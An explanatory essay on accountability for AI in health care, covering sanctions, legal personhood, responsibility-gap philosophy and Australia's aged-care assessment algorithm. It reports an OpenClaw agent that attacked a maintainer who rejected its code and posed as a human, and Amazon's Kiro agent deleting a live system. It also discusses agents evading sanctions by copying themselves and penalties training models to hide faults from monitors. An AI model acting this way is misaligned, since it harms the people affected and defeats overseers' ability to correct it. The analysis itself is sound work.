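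Cranefield and Oren also argue that accountability needs a standard of adequate performance. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25, the passenger has no complaint, even though 20 was possible. The nursing scheduler had no such standard. If the service also required a visit to every patient within, say, 90 days, missing that deadline would be a definite failure to ask about.

All this is still proposed research, and nobody has yet built such an agent for a health authority. Today's language models can discuss a decision and often accept a correction, but the correction may last only as long as the conversation. Unless someone stores the correction, changes the instructions or retrains the model, it will behave the same way with the next patient.

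An AI system's apology may mean little, as an incident from early 2026 shows. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system for autonomous agents, offered a code change to the widely used matplotlib project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It later posted an apology and immediately carried on submitting code to other projects. This doesn't prove that the apology was empty, because submitting code was not the offence. But a forum would want evidence that the agent would respond differently to its next rejection, and an apology doesn't provide it.

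### What a sanction on a machine would be

A forum could order an AI system withdrawn, have its developer retrain it, or take away money it controls. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, add cutting off its access to communication networks and cancelling its registration. They give four reasons for such sanctions: to deter bad conduct, satisfy people's sense of justice, take a faulty system out of use, and reform it.

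Some of these measures can work even if the AI system has no feelings about them. Withdrawing the appeals agent protects future patients. Retraining it also protects them if it works, but the insurer would have to test that. Money taken from the agent's account can pay for a patient's treatment if there is enough.

Deterrence requires more of the agent. It doesn't need feelings, but it must foresee the penalty and have a goal that the penalty would frustrate. An agent that tends to close files loses nothing from a fine unless a smaller balance stops it from closing them. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, so giving them property would make deterrence possible. That might work for an agent that trades and pays its own bills. But an insurer would have to make its agent vulnerable to penalties so that a court could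 penalize it, which seems a roundabout way to influence the insurer.

Retribution depends on what people believe about the machine. A patient might take some comfort from hearing that the insurer had deleted the agent, but probably not if the insurer installed a new copy the next morning.

Deterrence also brings back the problem of proxies. A forum can punish only the faults it detects, so it ends up judging an agent by the number of detected faults. If training penalises the agent for each detected fault, hiding a fault works as well as avoiding it. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it is accountable, to escape sanctions. That is plausible if the forum can see what the agent does. But if models are becoming harder to monitor, as AISI's tests suggest, the same penalties could train them to hide their faults.

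An AI agent may be able to escape a sanction by copying itself and returning with new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which shuts down to escape its liabilities and reopens under another name. Evading sanctions this way is harder for people, who can't easily change their bodies or relationships.

### The pragmatic case for legal personhood

An AI system's money can be seized only if the system can own money, which is one reason some people propose making AI systems legal persons. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, and most countries already treat companies this way.

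In May 2016 the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs suggested in a draft report that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", with obligations that included "making good any damage they may cause". In February 2017 Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this as a long-term option. But in October 2020 Parliament stated in a resolution on liability for AI that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary.

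Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto have since made the fullest case for a version of the idea. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical reasons and can separate. On this view, people could sue an AI system without giving it a vote or first settling whether it is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it could think. The status reflected the river's place as an ancestor to the local Māori people.

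Their main precedent is the law of the sea. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country, hidden behind several shell companies. Courts therefore allow a claim against the ship itself, and if no owner comes forward to pay, they can order the ship or its cargo sold. The AI equivalent would be an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then injures someone, there is no owner to sue, but a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

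One alternative is to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues reply that sponsors die, disappear or hide behind anonymous companies. They also say that an owner who can be found may escape liability by claiming not to have controlled or foreseen what the agent did.

The argument is fairly strong for agents that have no owner, but much weaker in public health. A named company made the cost predictor that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Doctronic runs the prescription agent in Utah, and CMS knows which contractors assess Medicare requests. The patient's difficulty in these cases is getting a known organisation to answer. Leibo and colleagues also set aside the companies behind the underlying models by assuming they already behave as they should, though these companies hold much of the evidence about a goal acquired in training.

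### The case that unaccountability is built in

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements leave nobody able to answer for what is done, however hard people try. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". They treat being accountable as a status, like being a company director, which institutions give to those they expect can perform the role. If nobody in an arrangement can justify conduct, submit to judgement and bear consequences, nobody can hold the status.

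The researchers began with 15 academic papers, chosen through a database search that returned 472 results and through the papers' own citations. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven worked in law, and seven studied or managed the social aspects of AI. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the team settled disagreements in meetings. They identified nine categories and divided them into 20 more specific conditions. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

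| Category | What goes wrong | How it might look at a health insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | So many people, firms or software agents share the work that none is answerable | The insurer, the vendor and the model's developer each blame another |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the actor at the centre | A patient's complaint names the appeals agent |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people who should follow them don't know them | The engineers have never read the rules on coverage decisions |
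| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace its cause | Staff can't say why a claim scored low |
| Moral incapacity | The actor cannot understand or experience consequences | A reprimand means nothing to the agent |
| Temporal rationalization | The system outpaces its overseers, or knowledge of it fades | The agent closes 10,000 files before the first monthly review |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame, or defer to the machine | A call handler says that the system decided |
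| Ideological rationalization | People present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | Executives tell regulators that nobody could oversee it |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come before accountability | The insurer cuts its audits to protect its savings |

Sanction incapacity and moral incapacity concern the machine directly, and Nguyen and colleagues hold that moral incapacity logically entails sanction incapacity. A sanction cannot work on a system that is unable to understand or experience consequences. One engineer they interviewed said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". A computer science professor compared AI to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner.

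If an AI system lacks moral capacity, it can't be punished in the full sense, because punishment needs someone who can suffer a loss and understand why. It can still be withdrawn or retrained, or have funds seized, and these measures can achieve their purpose even if the machine is aware of nothing. Leibo and colleagues count them as sanctions on the AI, while Nguyen and colleagues hold that a real sanction has to reach a subject, so the dispute is partly about what "sanction" means. The practical question is whether measures the machine doesn't feel will change the conduct of anyone who controls it.

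In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues place the framework's conditions on a scale by how hard they are to resolve. At one end are problems that existing methods can fix, such as a company that hasn't decided who is in charge. Most lie in the middle and require new rules or different incentives. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, where every candidate for it lacks the necessary capacities. Governments can then make people liable regardless of fault or restrict where the system can operate.

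As an illustration, they applied 20 diagnostic questions, one per condition, to OpenClaw and detected 17 of the conditions. A high count is to be expected, since OpenClaw is, by their own description, the most autonomous publicly documented agent system. They also warn that the results may not carry over to health care, where accountability works under different rules. The agent in the matplotlib incident had passed as a human coder, with its own blog and social media account, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. About a quarter of the online comments that the maintainer saw took the agent's side.

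Two findings from the interviews may matter more for health care than the count. Interviewees often asserted that nobody can sanction an AI, but without the legal or philosophical reasons that academics give. Many also described people in the field as unaware of the accountability standards that applied to their own work, a problem absent from all 15 papers. An insurer can fix that lack of awareness without settling whether a machine can experience punishment.

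### Whether companies are a good comparison

Companies seem to show that an entity can be held accountable without having feelings or moral capacity. A company has no body and feels no remorse, yet courts regularly fine companies, and the fines often change what they do.

A company answers through its people and assets, so corporate accountability doesn't show that an AI system itself can be called to account. A tribunal can summon a company's directors, read its minutes and question its staff. A fine reduces what shareholders own, and they can replace the managers. Directors may lose their jobs or reputations. The company itself has no feelings about a sanction, but the people affected do, and they can change how the company behaves.

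An AI system has no such people inside it. If a court fines the appeals agent, whoever supplied the agent's money bears the loss. If the insurer supplied it, the court could have fined the insurer directly and reached all of its money, instead of only the small part it gave the agent.

Companies also show how legal personhood can protect owners. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued William Carlton, alleging that he had split his taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court ruled in 1966 that this alone did not make Carlton personally liable.

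If an AI system could be a legal person, an insurer could use one to limit its own liability. Suppose an insurer registers its appeals agent as a legal person, gives it $50,000 and has no further liability for what it does. The agent wrongly closes 300 appeals, each for a $10,000 treatment. The patients are owed $3 million, but the agent can pay them only about $167 each. The insurer has avoided $3 million in treatment costs and lost $50,000, so it is $2.95 million better off and has a financial incentive to register another agent.

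As a partial safeguard, Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they may cause. The idea is modeled on the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners gave their slaves to do business with. The fund gave claimants something to collect but capped what the owner could lose. A modern version would protect patients only if the required sum kept pace with the possible harm, or if the owner had to pay any damages the fund did not cover.

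Besides money, an AI system comparable to a company would need an identity that survives updates and that nobody can shed by making a copy. This is hard to achieve because an insurer may run a thousand copies of one model at once, and the developer may replace the model after a patient is refused coverage but before the hearing. The law treats a company as the same company even when its staff changes. A registry could give an AI system similar continuity by recording which model, instructions and tools were in use on each date.

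The system would also need reliable records that it could not alter, and someone with the authority to speak for it and carry out a judgement. Leibo and colleagues discuss guardians for AI systems, who would act much like a board of directors. They also sketch a design in which agents may operate only under supervisors and within organisations, and those around an agent bear some of the penalty for its harmful acts. This design comes closest to how companies are held to account. It could work, but registrars, guardians, insurers and supervisors would then bear most of the accountability, while the agent provided evidence.

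### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Some legislatures have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

These laws are blunt, since they would also block a narrow form of personhood for an agent with no owner. They stop a company from setting up its software as a separate legal person with little money, at least under those states' own laws. Liability law still determines which human or company must pay when software causes harm. If Doctronic's agent in Utah recommends a renewal that injures a patient, the patient cannot sue the agent and has to bring any claim against the company, a physician or someone else whom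 the law already recognises.

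## The argument that no one is responsible, premise by premise

Compensating a patient for harm done by software does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued this about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, about autonomous weapons.

Matthias begins with the operating manual, which describes what a machine will do and so passes control of it from the maker to the user. If the machine behaves as described, the user is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the maker is. Machines that learn upset this arrangement because their behaviour keeps changing after the sale. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. A lift that learns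 by trial and error is bound to make some errors, but the user gave no wrong command and the maker could not have predicted the delay.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He considers blaming the programmer, the officer who sent the aircraft and the aircraft itself, and concludes that it would be unfair to blame any of them.

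Their shared argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible only for what they controlled and could foresee.
2. No one controls or foresees what an unsupervised learning system does in a given case.
3. The machine cannot be responsible.
4. Some harms call for someone to be responsible.

The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible for some of the harm such systems do. The fourth makes this a responsibility gap rather than bad luck. Matthias accepts that some losses are bad luck. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss. He expects people to keep using learning machines and wants morality and law to adapt. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons at all would be wrong.

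### What people could have foreseen

The first two premises fit together only if "foresee" means foreseeing the particular case. Suppose an ambulance service's triage program wrongly ranks two in every 1,000 emergencies as minor, and the service handles 50,000 emergencies a year. The director can expect about 100 of these errors a year but cannot predict whom they will affect.

Matthias argues that this kind of knowledge doesn't help to assign responsibility, because a statistic can't guarantee against error. But the director chose to run a program with that error rate, and a forum can ask why. The director has a good answer if human call handlers would have got 250 cases wrong, but a poor one if they would have got 40 wrong at a higher cost.

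Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes. He writes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, and that society as a whole decides to accept the risks of a program that detects lung cancer. He treats these as side issues, partly because he thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines. The cancer program is for rural areas that have no senior pathologist, so nobody is available to check its diagnoses. That is a fair defence of the rural clinic, but it doesn't apply to an insurer that could pay clinicians to read its requests and uses software because it is cheaper.

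In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) describes an engineer who sends out a vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify the risks. It injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted that accident, and she would be more to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where everyone took reasonable care. Königs thinks that people who believe in the gap have yet to identify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

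One reply is that nobody knows what reasonable care means for AI. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took proper precautions, and they consider such blameless failures acceptable if society keeps the risk as low as it can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, answer that this comes close to begging the question, because engineers have standards of care for bridges, while lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can write equivalent ones for AI. The claim that nobody knows what reasonable care means has some force in a new field, where a developer can follow every existing rule and still cause harm that a better rule would have prevented. It should lose force as regulators publish standards, because fewer people will be able to plead ignorance.

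In the health cases described so far, the second premise is mostly false. The makers of the cost-prediction program could have checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill, as outside researchers later did. Matthias himself says that people can test a trained network by giving it examples and observing its output. He worries more about systems that keep learning while in use, because any test of them soon goes out of date. In health administration, the premise is probably most plausible for an agent that learned an unwanted behavior during training at another company. Even then, an insurer could have checked a sample of the appeals its agent closed.

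Sparrow's second argument for the same premise is that if an agent acts on ends of its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But he means autonomy in a demanding sense, and says that weapons which only operate without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. Health software is autonomous only in this weaker sense. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think that people who blame a system's "autonomous" behaviour often rely on this ambiguity, which hides the choices somebody made about its training, its permissions and where to use it. Even when an agent is autonomous in the demanding sense, other people can still be responsible, as a ward manager can be for failing to supervise a nurse.

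### Answering without being to blame

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible". Suppose a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. He doesn't deserve blame, but most people would expect him to apologise to the family and tell them what happened. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) presents the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's explanation, which is that the driver is answerable because he caused the death and drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. On this view, if someone opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be behind it, they owe no explanation, because people have no general duty to guard against breaking vases.

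Doctors do have a duty to protect their patients. If a doctor relies on an opaque program that misses a skin cancer, her choice contributed to the harm, so she has to account for it. She might say that the program finds more cancers than she does, and this might be a complete answer. Giubilini argues that those who deny that medicine has a responsibility gap must have this sort of responsibility in mind. One of them, Daniel Tigard, adds that opacity is nothing new, since doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either. Hidden biases may affect those judgements, yet patients still expect doctors to answer for them.

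Giubilini reports an objection from Benjamin Lang and colleagues, who think this excuses the doctor too easily. Using the best available tool shows that she met her duty only if the tool is good enough, which is the point in dispute. They propose that developers, clinicians and others jointly assume responsibility for whatever existing rules don't cover. John Danaher likewise recommends that people accept responsibility for a hard choice instead of passing it on. Kiener (2022) grants for the sake of argument that gaps exist and asks whether people could close them at will. Relying on volunteers seems a weak policy for health care, because the company with the most to explain is probably the least likely to volunteer. A health authority can avoid this problem by refusing to buy software unless someone agrees beforehand to answer for it.

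Strict liability, or liability without fault, can fill part of the gap by compensating the patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that a new legal rule will be enough without any change in moral and social practice.

Giubilini's argument covers doctors who make the final decision themselves. When software decides alone, he thinks there might well be a responsibility gap at the level of the health system. But Kiener's two conditions seem to apply to the health authority too, since it has a duty to protect its patients and switched on the software.

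### Whether harm calls for a culprit

Philosophers broadly accept the third premise. Sparrow defends it by arguing that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

The fourth premise is more contentious. Sparrow defends it for war. He thinks that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for genuine accidents but objects to weapons that make it normal for nobody to be responsible. The family of a patient who died waiting for treatment surely has as good a claim to reasons as the family of an enemy soldier. But someone can give them reasons without being guilty of anything, so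 their claim is a stronger argument for requiring an explanation than for requiring that someone be to blame.

Königs doubts that responsibility gaps would matter much even if they existed, and he is unconvinced that they would encourage harmful behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take that worry seriously, because people who can routinely escape blame have less reason to work for safety. Everyone keeps a reason to be careful if careless people still face blame, but that reason largely disappears if the organisation kept no records and nobody can tell who was careless.

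Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They hold that either no one is to blame for the harm, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame, and that the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is acceptable. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to Königs that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Their disagreement is partly about words, since Königs says that if "gap" meant a problematic absence of responsibility, he would simply claim that gaps do not exist. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) treats the concept itself as defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, one about knowledge and one about control.

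Whatever philosophers decide, people may still want someone to punish. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. He fears such gaps will produce scapegoats and might eventually weaken trust in the law.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of this idea with a version of Sparrow's story. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" for the others. Participants then rated how responsible the pilot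 and the general were, on a scale from one to seven.

In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but its average score for moral responsibility was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not reliably different from the middle in Japan. The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the human and AI pilot versions. People seem to have shifted some of the blame to the general but left much of it with the AI.

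Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher, though they asked about responsibility, not punishment. They also used only one story, about a war crime, which is very different from a refused injection. The result should still worry patients' groups. If people readily blame a machine, an insurer can benefit from encouraging them to, and the ratings suggest that the person who deployed the machine will get less blame than someone who did the same thing in person.

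### Four gaps in one nursing service

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four responsibility gaps and argue that these can arise even with systems that don't learn. The invented nursing service is an example of this. Its scheduler didn't learn, but it maximised visits per hour and so never sent anyone to the remote villages.

| Gap | What is missing | In the nursing service |
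|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, given what they intended, knew or controlled | Mostly closed: managers chose the measure and could have worked out its effect |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | Open: a nurse can't tell a villager's daughter why nobody came |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | Open: the closed files have vanished from the figures |
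| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job, and are able and willing to do it | Open: nobody had the task of checking who went without visits |

The responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described hardly arises here. A manager might argue that visits per hour worked well as a measure when tested separately in the town and in the villages. That could soften the blame, but a few lines of arithmetic would have shown what happens when the software chooses between the two. The closing of the files is easier to excuse. A rule that closes inactive files and a rule that ignores distant patients can each look sensible to the person who wrote it. Someone might honestly fail to see what the rules do together, but that excuse no longer holds once the villages complain.

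The other gaps can arise without sophisticated AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research on how automation moves discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts who don't. Nurses used to decide whom to visit, and a neglected patient could complain to one of them. Whoever configured the scheduler now makes that decision and may never meet a patient. If that person works for a contractor, the contractor might also refuse to disclose how the scheduler works.

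Fixing one gap can leave the rest open. A clear explanation of the scheduling rule would let the nurse answer the daughter, but it would not alert an auditor to the closed files. A court could find the manager negligent without anyone at the service taking on the job of checking for neglected patients.

### Shared blame, misplaced blame and decisions nobody owns

People often use the term "responsibility gap" for other failures that need different remedies. One is the problem of many hands, which Königs sets aside because it doesn't depend on a machine's autonomy. Suppose a clerk enters an old address, an analyst merges two databases without checking them, and a manager ignores a warning, and a frail patient then misses a visit. All three are to blame, but establishing that takes an investigation, and the patient may not know whom to ask. A culpability gap, by contrast, would remain even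 after a perfect investigation.

Blame can also fall on the human operator nearest to a system, even when they had little control over it. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Medsker and Virmani see an example in an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, was supposed to fix a defect in a service that reports costs. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

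Medsker and Virmani go too far in saying that no human could have prevented the failure. By their own account, narrower permissions would have prevented it, and Amazon had a two-person approval rule that it had never extended to AI agents. The people who set those policies probably had more control than the engineer using the tool. Blaming the engineer would be like disciplining a nurse in the nursing service for missing a patient who was never on her list.

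Some organisations are arranged so that nobody is accountable for a decision. Dan Davies calls these arrangements "accountability sinks" in his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*. A rule book or even a simple computer system determines the decision, the staff who deal with the public cannot change it, and complaints never reach anyone who could. A call handler who tells a patient that the system decided may be telling the truth. But managers could have left the decision to a person, so they can be held accountable for the arrangement even if they never saw the patient's case.

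Air Canada similarly argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after it gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out how favourable the circumstances were, with one victim, one clear cause and a competent tribunal. Each of these is rare when patients lose out in a ranking of thousands of people.

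### A theorem about groups of people and AI agents

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into mathematics. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and ask whether anyone can divide responsibility for an outcome among them while meeting four conditions:

- Only members whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
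- No member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
- At least one member has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only where people and AI agents form a loop, for example when a program advises a doctor and then adjusts to what the doctor does. If officials review an AI's output but the AI receives no feedback, the problem does not arise, however autonomous the AI is.

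Each AI agent in the loop gets two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply each agent's two scores and take the lowest product in the loop, *a*. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*.

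If the loop has *n* members, their shares can total at most *n* × (1 − *a*), which is less than 100% whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30%, so together they bear at most 90% and nobody bears the remaining 10%. Audits and oversight boards cannot help unless they also make the AI agents less autonomous.

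Tibebu and Shemtaga open with an AI that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' protocol, but the simplified clinic they then model falls far below the threshold. Its *a* is 0.175, so the three members of the loop could bear up to 247.5% of the responsibility between them. Their trading system, at 0.621, is also below the threshold. They chose these scores for illustration and did not measure them in any real organisation. They also ran 3,000 simulated groups, which they say confirm only that the model is internally consistent.

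Real institutions seem unlikely to cross the threshold. Even the smallest loop, one person and one AI, needs an *a* above 0.5, meaning the supervisor would reject more than half of what the AI does. In Utah's prescription trial, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended, which would put its executive autonomy at roughly 0.09 for those decisions. A hospital that kept running a system whose actions its own doctors mostly rejected would bear much of the responsibility for the results.

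The conditions are also stricter than ordinary judgements of responsibility. A driver who runs a red light may have only a 5% chance of hitting anyone. If he does hit someone, most people would hold him fully responsible, but the second condition would cap his share at 5%. Courts can also hold each of several defendants liable for all of a harm that can't be divided among them, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. Their clinic passes the test only because the two AI programs may bear some of the responsibility. If machines can't be responsible, the doctor in the loop can bear at most 82.5%, and no one is responsible for the rest, even in this supposedly unproblematic case.

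The limit on foresight is also flawed. Tibebu and Shemtaga define foresight as the probability of an outcome given what a member knows and does. Suppose an agent's scheduling leaves patients waiting for more than a month in 90% of cases. Anyone who has read the figures can foresee a long wait with 90% confidence, however erratic the agent's individual choices are. If *a* is 0.7, the theorem would limit foresight to 30%. The limit therefore cannot hold for common outcomes, which are the ones a health authority is best placed to notice.

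Finally, the model assumes that no one outside the loop affects these outcomes. That excludes the director who bought the system, the developer who trained it and the regulator who allowed it, unless they take part in its daily operation. In a real health authority, the director can change the loop or shut it down. Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. A parliamentary committee that summons an authority's director already works on that basis, without calculating anyone's share.

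## When staff may not override the system: aged care in Australia

Since 1 November 2025, the staff who assess older Australians for help at home have been unable to change the level of support that an algorithm calculates from their answers. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire run by the federal health department. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm "rules-based". It applies fixed rules and does not learn, so its results cannot come from a goal learned in training. The case is useful because the government kept trained people in the process but took away their say over the result. Several forums have since tried to find out why.

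### How the tool reaches a result

An assessor visits or phones the older person and records answers about their health, mobility and circumstances, using one or more of 11 clinically validated tests where needed. One algorithm then places the person at one of eight levels of Support at Home, the federal programme that pays for home care, or classifies them as ineligible. A second algorithm sets their priority, which decides their place in the queue.

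Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the first algorithm. The first layer covers what the person can do, the second covers how well existing help meets their needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. If two women cannot shower alone but one has a daughter who helps her every morning, the tool would presumably give more support to the other. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but do not include the regression equations that make up the third. These equations give each factor a weight.

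Under the Aged Care Act, a human assessment delegate formally approves the services and decides the level, and the decision carries the delegate's name. But the Act also requires delegates to follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department reads those criteria as allowing no ongoing level except the one the tool produces.

### The removal of the override

The department tried out the questionnaire for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry did not review the model. It wrote that examining whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope", but that in its opinion the possibility of keeping one was an important consideration. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before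 using it to determine funding.

The trial produced little data from some tests. Fewer than 3% of participants took the tests for incontinence or for depression in old age, probably because few met the criteria, so each test has at most about 660 results. Assessors also seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

Taylor Fry understood that further testing would help decide how far a person kept the final say, but ministers seem to have decided before then. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors still expected to have an override, and Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised one. HelloCare (2026) reports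 that it was removed without consultation or announcement, and that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of the group's intentions.

The released papers include the instructions from October 2025. A new edition of the assessment manual limited overrides to residential care and short-term care, such as support at the end of life. Assessors were not to use the function to move someone from level 3 to level 4, for example. The override button stayed in the software, but anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational", but the contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, so the organisations had a strong incentive to make their staff follow the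 rules.

Officials also drafted answers to questions they expected, including how anyone would know that the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. They cited the 22,000 assessments, the judgement that assessors still use when filling in the questionnaire, and the department's plans to monitor the algorithm. This answer is weak because the number of assessments shows how much data went into the tool, not how often it assigns the right level. The outside reviewer of those data had also expressly declined to say whether the tool could be used without a human decision-maker.

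The legal basis was also hard to see. The department cited section 81-10 of the Rules and said it was acting on "clear legal guidance". In *Senate Speech* on 11 March 2026, Senator Scarr objected that the section does not mention overriding, that the ban was in a user guide, and that the parliamentary scrutiny committee had not heard about it. They may both be right. Criteria that fix the level for every combination of answers rule out any other level without mentioning overrides, but a parliament can easily miss a ban that is only implied.

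### The department's case

The department argues mainly that a fixed rule is fairer, because two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same person, while a rule gives people with similar needs the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* says that several Australian programmes have promised to replace fallible human judgement with something more consistent, efficient and fair.

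Money for care is also short. In October 2025, before the change, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, cites a finding by the television programme *Four Corners* that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. The petition uses this figure against the algorithm, but it is better evidence of the shortage, because those people died before staff lost the power to override the algorithm. If the budget is fixed, there is good reason to limit assessors' discretion, because an assessor who raises one person's level takes money from somebody further down the queue whom the assessor will never meet.

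The department's consistency argument for abolishing overrides depends on how accurate the algorithm is, because a consistent result can be consistently wrong. Suppose 100 people all need level 5. Assessors using their own judgement put 60 of them at level 5, 20 at level 4 and 20 at level 6, while the algorithm puts all 100 at level 4. The algorithm is more consistent, but it gets every case wrong. With different numbers, it could be much more accurate than the assessors. Some inconsistency also remains without overrides, since two assessors can still answer the same question differently.

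Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, also argued that restoring the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and lengthen waits to around five months. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports this claim and calls it unsubstantiated. Rae also said that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if each override added A$20,000 a year to a person's funding, A$6 billion would pay for 300,000 years of extra support.

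Rae could reply that assessors would also raise the level of many people whom the tool had classified correctly. That might happen, since an assessor sees the client's need and not the budget. But the department would have to compare assessors' errors with the tool's to show it, and it has not published such a comparison. The dispute has also produced little evidence on the separate question of whether human overrides generally improve decisions.

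### Complaints, reviews and the missing error rate

An older person, or someone registered as their supporter, can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. Liao reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them.

| Outcome of the review | Requests |
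|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

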